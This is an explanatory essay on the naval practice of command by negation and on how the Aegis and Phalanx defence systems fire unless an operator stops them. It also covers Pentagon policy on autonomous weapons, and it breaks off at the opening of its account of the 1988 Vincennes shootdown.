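# Command by negation and act-then-report authority for autonomous agents

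## What command by negation is and why navies use it

Command by negation is a way of delegating authority that the US Navy uses to run groups of warships. A senior officer hands a task to a subordinate in advance. The subordinate carries it out without asking, keeps the senior officer informed, and stops only if that officer objects. Allied navies call it command by veto. Navies developed the idea for people, but similar arrangements now apply to machines. Some air-defense systems fire unless an operator stops them. Airline pilots obey collision-avoidance equipment first and report to the controller afterwards. Some AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions) keep going until the user interrupts.

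In early 2024 the destroyer USS Mason was patrolling the southern Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia in Yemen, were firing missiles and drones at merchant ships and the warships guarding them. Some of the missiles were ballistic and came in at about five times the speed of sound. The Mason's captain, Commander Justin Smith, told the CBS program 60 Minutes that the crew could see a missile when it was one to two minutes away, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. The admiral commanding the strike group was on an aircraft carrier about five miles away. Smith needed the authority to act in advance, because nine seconds is not long enough to contact the flagship, describe a radar contact and wait for a reply.

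*Joint Maritime Operations* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's shared American doctrine for war at sea, explains command by negation as a result of distance. Because the ships of a naval force are often far apart, the commander plans responses to a likely threat beforehand and delegates some of the fighting. The subordinate must then act "without delay" while always keeping the superior informed. The passage does not require the subordinate to wait between reporting an action and taking it. A subordinate with half an hour to respond can announce the action first, which gives the superior time to forbid it, but one with nine seconds will shoot first and explain afterward. The doctrine covers both cases, although the superior has a real veto only in the first.

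### Who may act without asking

Command by negation works within an organization the Navy calls composite warfare. The officer in tactical command leads it, and is usually the senior officer present or someone that officer has delegated the job to. A carrier group may face a submarine, a bomber raid and a missile boat in the same hour, which is too much for one person to fight. So the officer in tactical command can divide the work by type of threat among warfare commanders. There can be separate commanders for air and missile defense, submarines, surface ships, strikes on targets ashore and information operations.

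The officer in tactical command can also appoint an intermediate composite warfare commander, who directs the defense of the force and supervises the warfare commanders by negation. The officer in tactical command keeps close control of attacks on the shore and some sea-control operations. Even on paper, then, the Navy delegates defense most freely, because the enemy controls the timing.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warfare commanders may act on their own initiative. Commanders of functional groups, who have narrower or shorter jobs such as mine warfare or running the screen of escorts, may do so if a superior has authorized them. Coordinators manage shared resources, such as helicopters and airspace, and carry out the other commanders' requests, but may not act on their own initiative. Commanders assigned a function also receive the authority it requires, so an air defense commander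 doesn't need separate permission for each order. Several commanders can use different weapons and sensors aboard the same ship, but only one may direct where it goes.

### How the Navy arrived at it

The U.S. Navy's *Fleet Warfare* (2021), its doctrine for fleet-level combat, describes the night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942, when destroyer captains had to ask the task force commander before launching torpedoes. Night actions moved fast, and by the time permission came, their aim was out of date and the best moment to fire had passed. A year later, Captain Arleigh Burke obtained authority to engage as soon as radar found the enemy. At the Battle of Cape St. George, Burke's squadron destroyed three Japanese ships, damaged another and lost none of its own. Burke had also moved the destroyers to the front of the formation, so the new authority was not the only change, but the new position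 would have been of little use if captains still had to ask permission to fire.

The formal system dates from the late 1970s. Captain P. J. Doerr, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in April 1986, credited it to another destroyer officer, Captain Stuart D. Landersman. Air defense had had its own delegated commander, known by the call sign Alpha Whiskey, for decades. Anti-submarine and anti-surface warfare had no equivalent. After Vietnam, battle group commanders concentrated on striking targets ashore and informally left the war at sea to the captain of the carrier they sailed in. He was busy with the flight deck, so fairly junior officers ended up keeping track of enemy submarines and ships. Landersman proposed extending the Alpha Whiskey arrangement and putting senior, experienced officers in charge of each area.

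Doerr argued for delegation because a war with the Soviet Union would be too large and fast for one commander to control in detail, even with a good staff. One commander's battle might cover most of the Norwegian Sea, and the speed of modern weapons would cut the time for decisions to "tens of minutes." Doerr was not a neutral observer, having done one of these jobs aboard the carrier Midway for part of the early 1980s. But the article concedes that in a small group of one carrier and five escorts, the scheme often meant too much organization and too much delegation, and that many officers thought a competent admiral could manage such a group with an ordinary staff. Doerr blamed most of the faults on unrealistic exercises and considered larger exercises in the Pacific in 1981, 1983 and 1985 better tests. Thirty-five years later, the U.S. Navy still described command by negation as untested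 in fleet warfare on a global scale.

A superior can veto an action only if they know about it beforehand. Naval officers give this notice with a standard form of message called UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed." Suppose a frigate finds an enemy submarine at 14:00, and its captain signals the antisubmarine commander, "UNODIR, attacking with torpedoes at 14:20." If no answer comes by 14:20, the frigate attacks. The twenty minutes are the veto window, the time between notice of an intended action and the moment after which nobody can stop it. If the captain had requested permission instead, the frigate would have had to wait for a reply. With UNODIR, silence counts as consent, so a busy superior needs to answer only the messages that look wrong.

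### Approval, veto and acting first

The frigate's captain could have worked under any of three arrangements. Under approval, the subordinate needs the superior's permission before acting. Under a veto, the subordinate goes ahead unless the superior objects. Experimenters who study people working with automation call these first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under act-then-report authority, the subordinate acts at once and informs the superior afterwards. The superior can then correct or undo the action but can't prevent it.

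The arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the supervisor, who holds the veto or would give the approval, does nothing. The supervisor may be distracted, out of radio contact or just slow. If the ship needs approval to fire, an incoming missile arrives unopposed. If the ship works under a veto, it fires, even if the crew has mistaken an airliner for an attacker. With act-then-report authority, even an attentive supervisor can affect only the next shot. A navy choosing among the arrangements is therefore choosing which mistake will follow when the supervisor is absent. A navy that expects missiles more often than airliners has an obvious reason to prefer the veto, but that reason weakens as the number of friendly or civilian aircraft nearby increases.

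The same distinctions appear in a scale that engineers still use for machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely operated underwater vehicles, and they set out ten levels of automation. At level one the human does all the deciding. Over the next three levels the computer lists options, then recommends one, then selects an action that the human may or may not take. The levels that matter here come after that:

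| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Approval |
| 6 | Announces the action and leaves time to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human | Act-then-report |
| 8 | Acts, then tells the human only if asked | None of the three |

At levels nine and ten, the computer also decides whether to tell the human what it has done. Act-then-report authority stops at level seven, and it differs from letting the machine act on its own only in that the machine must report its actions.

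The wording of level six has changed. In the 1978 version, the computer was to inform the human in plenty of time to stop the action. In the version Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the human had a restricted time to veto. These requirements are quite different, but a system built to either one can be described as level six. Shneiderman (2020) objects more broadly to scales that run from human control to computer autonomy, because they imply that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman prefers to measure the two separately and aim for high levels of both. This matters in practice for vetoes, because an officer with twenty minutes and a clear account of the target can control a level-six system in a way that an officer with five seconds and a symbol on a screen cannot.

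### How many seconds there are

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is round, so a missile skimming the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is quite close. The usual approximation for the distance at which a radar can first see it is

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the radar in meters and h₂ is the height of the missile. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and the 4.12 allows for that; for a perfectly straight line of sight the figure would be about 3.57. With a radar 16 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, d is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km.

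The crew can't spend all of that distance thinking. They first need a track, meaning a radar contact that the combat system follows over time and labels friendly, hostile or unknown. Their own interceptor then needs time to fly out and meet the missile. If the meeting is to happen at distance x from the ship, the time left for a decision is

T = (d − x)/v − x/u − c

where v is the speed of the missile, u is the average speed of the interceptor and c is the time it takes to form and classify the track. Take 10 seconds for the track, an interceptor averaging 800 m/s and an intercept at 5 km. These are illustrative values and describe no particular ship. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 290 m/s, needs about 71 seconds to get from the horizon to the intercept point. The track uses up 10 of those and the interceptor's flight about 6, which leaves 55. At 880 m/s the missile covers the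 same stretch in about 23.5 seconds, and after the same deductions the crew has 7.

Tripling the missile's speed has cut the time for a decision by a factor of nearly eight, because the deductions stay the same while the total shrinks. Changing the other values helps less than one might hope:

| Illustrative case | Time left at 290 m/s | Time left at 880 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar at 16 m, intercept at 5 km | 55 s | 7 s |
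| Radar at 32 m, intercept at 5 km | 79 s | 15 s |
| Radar at 16 m, intercept at 13 km | 18 s | None |

Doubling the height of the radar would require a different ship and would give the crew about eight more seconds against the fast missile. Intercepting farther out is safer because it leaves time for a second shot, but it gives the crew less time to think. The 13 km in the last row is roughly eight miles. According to officials quoted in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, American destroyers had been stopping such missiles at eight miles or more until January 2024, when one came within a mile of USS Gravely and the ship's automated gun shot it down.

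This calculation leaves out aircraft, which can spot a low missile well beyond the ship's horizon and pass the track down. It also leaves out ballistic missiles, which arrive from so high up that the horizon hardly matters, though their speed cancels much of the extra warning time, judging by Smith's 9 to 15 seconds.

In 55 seconds, a captain can hear a report, ask a question and perhaps hear from the air defense commander on another ship. In 7 seconds, only someone already looking at the right console with a hand near the right switch can stop the shot. So as missiles get faster, the person who can veto a shot in time changes from the admiral to the captain and then to the operator, and everyone higher up hears about it afterwards. Doerr's tens of minutes apply to fleet movements, where command by negation can work as described. For the last half-minute of a missile's flight, the Navy lets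 the Aegis combat system fire under rules that the crew entered beforehand, unless an operator stops it.

The reasons for using command by negation do not justify it when there is plenty of time. The Department of the Navy's *Naval Command and Control* (1995) distinguished "detailed control," in which commanders supervise closely and give explicit orders, from the looser "mission control." It recommended detailed control when time is not critical, when safety depends on following procedure closely, or when restrictive rules on the use of force require close monitoring. Detailed control fails when events move quickly or when something interrupts the reports going up or the orders coming down.

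### Superiors who interfere and superiors who stay silent

In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King complained that senior officers habitually told subordinates "how" as well as "what" to do, in such detail that little initiative survived. The Department of the Navy reprinted the complaint at the front of its doctrine in 1995. A veto can make the habit worse, because a superior with a good data link sees much the same picture as the subordinate and has standing permission to cancel what the subordinate is doing. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, argued that officers who feel micromanaged lose the confidence to act by themselves, and lack practice at it when battle overwhelms their superiors. If that is right, a veto can turn into a requirement for approval without any change in the rules, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled will eventually start asking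 first. Schaub offered this as reasoning and did not measure how often it happens.

A subordinate can't always tell whether a superior's silence means approval. *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command* (Virgadamo, 2019) pointed out that command by negation assumes the commander can see what the subordinate is doing and can get a "no" through. Both depend on radio, and a fleet that wants to stay hidden turns its transmitters off. The Navy practiced this in exercises between 1956 and 1972, and one exercise report found that too little information passed between the officer in tactical command and the scattered ships. In those conditions a UNODIR message or the answer to it may never arrive, and the subordinate hears the same silence as when a superior approves. Silence can be hard to interpret even when the radios work, as in 2024, when a carrier strike group's command stayed silent while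 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American jets.

Naval writers also disagree about whether command by negation is a kind of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to find the means. The label matters to the Navy because the American joint forces officially prefer mission command. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 2012 that the services were using different phrases for the same idea, and the U.S. Navy calls command by negation a "nuanced form" of mission command. Schaub, an Army major studying at the Naval War College, disagreed, drawing on the historian Martin van Creveld's view that an organization short of information can either gather more of it or arrange itself to need less. Schaub argued that mission command reduces the need for information, while command by negation gathers more, because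 it relies on a constant flow of data to a commander who can overrule less informed subordinates. The Navy's fleet doctrine cites the same passage of van Creveld but classifies the Navy's own tradition as a way of needing less information.

Written doctrine does not support the claim in Schaub's paper that command by negation implies all action requires approval by default. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that warfare commanders may "autonomously initiate action." The critics have a stronger case about how the Navy operates in practice. Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote in 2018 that most officers with more than a year in the fleet would know that mission command was not the Navy's default, whatever its publications claimed. Virgadamo, a naval officer, wrote that the freedom to act without asking is mainly a freedom to defend oneself, which is different from taking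 the initiative.

Virgadamo also reported one of the few experiments on the question, from the Swedish National Defence College. Participants fought simulated fires under directive command, under command by negation or in a control condition, while the researchers varied the number of units and the time pressure. Command by negation did better overall. But with many units and heavy time pressure, all the arrangements did equally badly, which is a problem for a method promoted mainly for its speed. Virgadamo doubted, however, that a future fleet would have a choice. If an enemy jams the links between ships, captains will have to act without anyone able to veto their decisions, and what they do will depend on how clearly someone explained the purpose beforehand.

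## How Aegis and Phalanx fire unless stopped

In their most automatic settings, Aegis and Phalanx fire unless a person stops them. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to its missiles. Because it may have to fire before anyone can respond, it needs clear instructions beforehand, as does a captain who may lose contact with an admiral. The crew supplies these instructions as doctrine statements, rules that specify which tracks Aegis should identify, report or engage, and how. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for missiles that get past the other defenses, uses much simpler rules.

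### From radar contact to launch

*Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by Navy commander Montgomery (2019), gives one of the fuller open accounts of an Aegis engagement. The engagement starts with the radar, which has flat panels fixed to the ship and steers its beams electronically. This lets it search the sky, guide missiles and follow more than 100 targets at once. When the radar picks up a contact, the computers form a track and compare its features with the doctrine statements. The features include the track's position, speed, course, any identity it already has, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. They also include its reply to IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a coded radio exchange that aircraft use to show they are friendly.

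Aegis classifies a track as a friendly aircraft if it has the speed and height of a jet and the right military code. If the features suggest an incoming missile instead, the weapons computers work out how an interceptor could meet it and select a weapon. Aegis can then launch without further human action. Operators watch the whole sequence on their consoles, so they have several chances to correct a wrong identity before the launch if they notice it.

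The Navy doesn't publish its doctrine statements, but they have an if-then form, and an invented one is enough to show how they work:

*If a track is in the air, below 100 m, faster than 250 m/s, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship, and has given no friendly IFF reply, then engage it.*

An airliner at cruising height fails this test because of its altitude, but a friendly fighter flying low and fast toward the ship with a broken IFF set passes it, as does a missile skimming the waves. The crew could protect the fighter by exempting a corridor for returning aircraft, but a missile might then come in along the same corridor. Adding conditions to a rule generally spares more friendly aircraft but also lets more missiles through.

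A one-degree error in a track's estimated course can determine whether it meets the condition about passing within 2 km, and so whether the rule applies. A track at range R whose course is an angle θ off the direct line to the ship will pass at a distance of about R sin θ. At a range of 20 km, an aircraft 5 degrees off that line will pass 1.7 km from the ship and meet the condition, while one 6 degrees off will pass 2.1 km away and fail it.

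Statements can also combine in unintended ways. Suppose one rule labels any unidentified aircraft from a certain direction as hostile, and another engages hostile aircraft within 20 km. Each rule looks reasonable alone, because the first only changes a label and the second applies only to hostile aircraft. Together they will shoot down an airliner that comes within 20 km from that direction and doesn't answer. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they distrusted the system partly because people did not understand how the statements interacted.

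### Writing, testing and switching on the rules

Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet in the region. The operators then write general rules and rules for particular threats. They should update these when the ship moves to a different region, because a rule that works well in an empty ocean may be dangerous under a busy air route. People therefore make some of the judgments behind an automatic engagement weeks beforehand, when nobody knows which aircraft will be there.

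Aegis ships have a training system that can feed simulated tracks to the consoles, so a crew can see how a statement behaves before using it with live missiles. Public accounts don't establish how many simulated tracks a statement must handle correctly, or how often crews find faults this way. A statement has no effect until someone activates it, and the crew can deactivate it later. Deactivating a bad statement before a track meets its conditions is the easiest way to prevent a mistaken shot, but someone has to foresee the mistake.

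Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), which Montgomery draws on, lists four modes for the engagement itself:

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track and the weapon data | Direct the engagement |
| Semi-auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Still take an action to fire |
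| Auto-special | Fires at any track that meets the statement | Nothing, unless the shot should stop |

Despite its name, auto SM still needs approval. Only auto-special gives the crew a veto. Public sources also differ on the names. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) also lists four modes, but calls them semiautomatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. In Singer's version, people set the priorities in automatic special, and casualty is the most automatic mode, meant for saving the ship. The two books may describe different generations of the software. Either way, a report that a ship had Aegis "in automatic" does not establish whether anyone had to approve the shot.

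### How often the Navy lets Aegis fire by itself

At least in peacetime, Aegis fires automatically less often than its design allows. According to Montgomery, the Navy deliberately puts a human break between detecting a target and firing at it. Crews write this break into the doctrine statements, and they also have a physical lock, the key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. Turning it off disables the ship's vertical missile launchers.

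No missile launches while the key switch is off, whatever the doctrine statements contain. Once it is on, a missile launches unless someone intervenes, provided a suitable statement is in auto-special. A crew can thus go from approving launches to vetoing them as quickly as someone can turn the key, although the captain may need much longer to decide that the situation calls for it.

Montgomery's interviews with operators produced two explanations for the human break. The first was responsibility. A captain can delegate some duties to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat center, but officers generally expect a human, specifically the captain, to make the decision to kill. The second was distrust of the machine. Operators worried about the complicated doctrine statements and about the radar, which can show false contacts and miss real ones in a turbulent atmosphere or near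 a cluttered coastline. The Navy keeps the radar's error rate secret, so outsiders can't tell how justified this worry is.

Montgomery considered the break increasingly dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. Aegis can fire by itself, but the crew has set it to wait for permission. The short time to respond is consistent with the calculation for fast sea-skimming missiles, in which a crew had about seven seconds to decide in a fairly favorable case.

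The operators' complaint counts against removing the human break, however. If they don't understand how their rules interact, then without the break, a recommendation they find confusing becomes a launch. Keeping the break doesn't solve the problem either, since an operator with seven seconds and a misleading display is likely to approve the wrong shot. Montgomery proposed making the system's behavior more predictable and easier to trace, so that crews would have grounds for trusting it, which would help with or without the break.

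These interviews took place before American destroyers began shooting down Houthi missiles in the Red Sea in 2023. The Navy has not published which modes the ships used there. Captains may have changed their peacetime habit, and having 9 to 15 seconds to respond would have been a good reason to do so.

### Stopping a missile after the order to fire

American air defense doctrine has two similar-sounding orders for interrupting an engagement already under way. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it also requires the crew to stop those missiles from reaching the target, if technically possible. An officer who recognizes the target as an airliner after a missile has been launched needs to order "hold fire", because a crew that hears "cease fire" will let the missile continue.

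How a crew can stop a missile in flight depends on the missile. In the last part of its flight, a standard SM-2, the Navy's long-serving air defense missile, homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If the crew switches off that beam, the missile has nothing to follow. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar and can find the target without the ship's beam, so the crew would need another way to stop it, such as a command to self-destruct. Little public information is available on how long such a command takes and how close to the target it still works.

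This second chance lasts only as long as the flight. An interceptor averaging 800 m/s takes 50 seconds to reach a target 40 km away, which is enough time for someone to check the track again and object. It covers 5 km in about 6 seconds. The crew therefore has more time to recall a missile when the target is far from the ship, which is also when it has more time to think before firing.

### Phalanx

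Phalanx has a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels, below a white dome that holds its own search and tracking radars. Its range is about a mile. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and a computer corrects the aim to bring them together. In automatic mode, the mount searches, selects a threat, tracks it, fires, checks whether it has destroyed the target and stops, all by itself. In manual mode, it does everything up to the shot, then waits for an operator to press the firing button.

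Phalanx uses a cruder test for threats than an Aegis doctrine statement. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, is moving within a set speed range and could still hit the ship. Phalanx has no IFF of its own, so it can't tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one. Later versions added an infrared camera that gives the operator a picture, mainly for use against small boats and slow aircraft. Against missiles, the safeguard is largely the crew's decision to put the gun in automatic, which they should do only when nothing friendly is likely to fly toward the ship.

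An operator can hold fire from a control panel or take the gun out of automatic mode, but has very little time to do so. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last mile in about five and a half seconds, and one at 880 m/s needs less than two. Recent versions of the gun fire 75 rounds a second. If a person takes one second to realize that the gun is shooting at the wrong target and another to hit the switch, the gun will have fired up to 150 rounds, and those that miss may travel for miles.

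### The record of Phalanx

In three of five well-known cases, the Phalanx gun hit something friendly. In another it failed to fire, and in the fifth it saved the ship.

| Ship and date | Setting of the gun | Who could have changed the outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, May 1987 | Not in automatic | The captain and the tactical action officer, by readying it | 37 sailors killed |
| USS El Paso, October 1989 | Automatic, judging by its second burst | The crew running the exercise, by holding fire after the first hit | An officer killed and a petty officer injured on USS Iwo Jima |
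| USS Jarrett, February 1991 | Automatic, in the usual account | The gun's operator, within a second or two | Four rounds hit USS Missouri; accounts differ on whether a sailor had a minor injury |
| Yugiri, June 1996 | Fired on an officer's order | The gunnery officer, by waiting | A US A-6 attack plane lost; both crew members ejected safely |
| USS Gravely, January 2024 | Not public | The crew, in about five seconds | None to the ship |

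The El Paso, an amphibious cargo ship, was practicing against a target drone off the U.S. East Coast. Phalanx hit the drone, as the crew intended, but the gun's computer still classed the falling drone as a threat and the gun fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship Iwo Jima, which was in the line of fire. Everyone present had agreed to the shooting in general, but no one made a new decision to fire the second burst. To stop it, the crew would have had to veto it just when they had reason to think the job was finished.

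The Jarrett's gun fired in real combat, after Iraqi forces launched Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward the battleship Missouri, which was shelling the coast of Kuwait. The Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that gives an enemy missile a false target on radar. In the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, a few miles away, locked on to the chaff and fired through it into the Missouri. A British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down one of the Iraqi missiles. The missile attack gave the Jarrett's crew an excellent reason to have the gun in automatic, but it also meant that the air was full of decoys.

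Some people familiar with the episode doubt that account, because chaff drifts slowly and Phalanx should reject slow objects. They suspect that an operator fired a few rounds by hand, though no evidence of this has emerged. The lesson of the case depends on which account is right. If the gun locked on to chaff, the crew had no realistic time to veto the burst. But if someone pressed the button by mistake, the Jarrett incident was, like the Yugiri's, an error by the person who was supposed to be the safeguard.

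The Japanese destroyer Yugiri was training with the US Navy some 1,500 miles west of Hawaii when its Phalanx gun locked on to an American A-6 instead of the target the plane was towing. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. So the crew did require human approval, but the officer gave it too early. Approval can protect a friendly plane only if the person giving it knows where the plane is. After the order, the gun's radar controlled which object it followed. A separate interlock that prevented firing while the A-6 was within range would have protected the pilots even if the officer made a mistake.

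The frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at it in the Persian Gulf on the evening of May 17, 1987, apparently by mistake. The first missile came from about 22 nautical miles away and took roughly two minutes to arrive. The crew had known about the aircraft for much longer and had radioed it, but they did not recognize the missiles until a lookout saw one seconds before it hit. They never got the Phalanx into automatic. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the captain and the tactical action officer for failing to ready the ship's defenses. Their rules of engagement allowed them to defend the ship without waiting for Washington.

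Automatic mode alone might not have saved the Stark. The gun was at the back of the ship, and the missiles came from ahead and to the left, where the superstructure blocked its view, so the crew would also have had to turn the ship. But they had no chance of using the gun until someone noticed the danger. Neither a veto nor an approval rule has any effect until the crew switches the weapon on, and on the Stark the decision that mattered came before that point. Fourteen months later, with the Stark in recent memory, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

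The Gravely's gun had much less time. It shot down the Houthi missile within a mile of the ship, and at about 290 m/s the missile was some five and a half seconds from impact. A crew that had to study the track and press a button might still have fired in time, but a late report or doubt about the target could have used up those seconds. The Navy hasn't published the gun's mode or explained why the longer-range defenses didn't stop the missile sooner. The case is good evidence that a last-ditch automatic gun can be worth having, but weaker evidence about how much the automatic mode contributed.

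A comparison of deaths, which seems to favor leaving the gun in automatic (37 on the Stark against one on the Iwo Jima), leaves out how long the guns have spent in each mode. Three stray engagements in a decade are a lot if crews use automatic mode for only a few hours a year, but few if they leave it on for months. Those hours are not public, and neither are the occasions when an operator held fire just in time. Two of the three stray engagements also took place in exercises, where no missile was coming and the crew could have accepted a slower gun with more interlocks.

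### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on such weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies includes the revised text as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It applies to guided weapons and their launchers, but not to mines or autonomous cyber tools.

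The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which is an autonomous weapon that operators can override but that needs no further input from them before it fires. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in auto-special both fit this definition.

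Aegis counts as autonomous despite its firing key, because the directive classes any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, even if its crew normally keeps it in the semi-autonomous one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, describes a similar case. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company says a person makes the final decision to strike. According to the article, whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act on its own. When the Pentagon decides whether to permit a weapon's development, however, it considers the modes the weapon has.

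Normally, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they select and engage "materiel targets," meaning equipment, for local defense against a time-critical or saturation attack. A saturation attack involves too many missiles or aircraft for a crew to deal with one by one. The weapon must also be defending a base, vehicle or ship with people in it. Ordinary acquisition and testing rules still apply, and the department should document why the exemption fits.

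These conditions describe Phalanx almost exactly. They also explain why an automatic gun can be acceptable on a destroyer when a similar gun roaming a city in search of enemies would face a full review. The ship's crew shares the danger, the target is already coming toward them, and delay would make the weapon useless. The restriction to equipment still leaves a difficulty, because an aircraft is equipment with a pilot inside. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), excluded selecting humans as targets, which left the same difficulty.

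The 2023 revision also widened the exemption to include networked defense, in which the weapon need not be at the base or on the ship it protects, and the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. When there is no crew aboard, an automatic shot protects only a machine, so the case for risking a mistaken kill is weaker, though the time pressure is the same. The department evidently considered time pressure and operator supervision enough to justify skipping the senior review, even where no American life was immediately at stake.

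Exempt weapons must still meet the general requirements. Tests must give confidence that the weapon will work against an adapting enemy, and the controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or get further input. This last requirement addresses events like the El Paso's second burst. The falling drone still met the computer's criteria for a target, but the crew did not intend to keep shooting at it with another ship behind it.

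### No rule that a human approves each shot

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't define "appropriate." According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For a defensive gun, that judgment may be a captain's decision to switch on automatic mode in a particular stretch of water. The same decision would leave much more undecided if the weapon searched for targets far from its operators.

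A general rule requiring human approval to fire would have forbidden Phalanx to fire by itself during a saturation attack, when a crew most needs it to. The Pentagon instead chose to regulate how the military develops and uses such weapons. The official responsible for the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

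The misunderstanding persists inside the department. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the directive always keeps a human in the loop. That is wrong as a description of the rules, but the official may have been describing practice, since it is close to Montgomery's account of how the Navy runs Aegis in peacetime. The difference matters because a captain can change the practice by turning a key.

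The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that operators of an operator-supervised weapon be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." It sets no minimum time for the operator to react, and it doesn't require that the operator be able to prevent the first shot. A gun that fires 75 rounds before anyone can react might meet the definition or fail it, depending on what is behind the target.

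### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3, and notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may still be in force.

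The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A veto meets this definition, but act-then-report authority could too, since an operator can take corrective action after the damage. If the Pentagon used the same definition for air defense, it would require less than the 2023 glossary does, which is that the operator be able to end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

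Congress may set a stricter standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the human-judgment requirement into law in its draft of the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or terminate, include a fail-safe for manual control, provide enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and keep records of how they selected their targets. The draft bars autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but for conventional weapons it requires supervision, not approval of each shot.

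The committee also proposed a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the Navy had published a similar one for Phalanx, outsiders could check whether the Jarrett's gun really fired at chaff, and how often operators have stopped a Phalanx from shooting at a friendly plane.

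## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's captain, Will Rogers III, mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. About two and a half minutes before the shot, one of Rogers's officers radioed the intention to fire to the admiral commanding the American task force, who agreed. The admiral had time to forbid the shot, whereas an operator had at most a second or two to intervene in the stray Phalanx bursts.

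The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it. His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's computer tapes, which recorded the airliner's height, speed and IFF replies second by second and many of the buttons the operators pressed. The tapes did not cover the consoles of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so nobody can check what those three had on their screens. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments to the report and differed on some important points.

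The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, held its own inquiry. According to *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), the airliner's crew was properly qualified, and the inquiry found no sign that they were physically or psychologically unfit.

### Seven minutes from takeoff to impact

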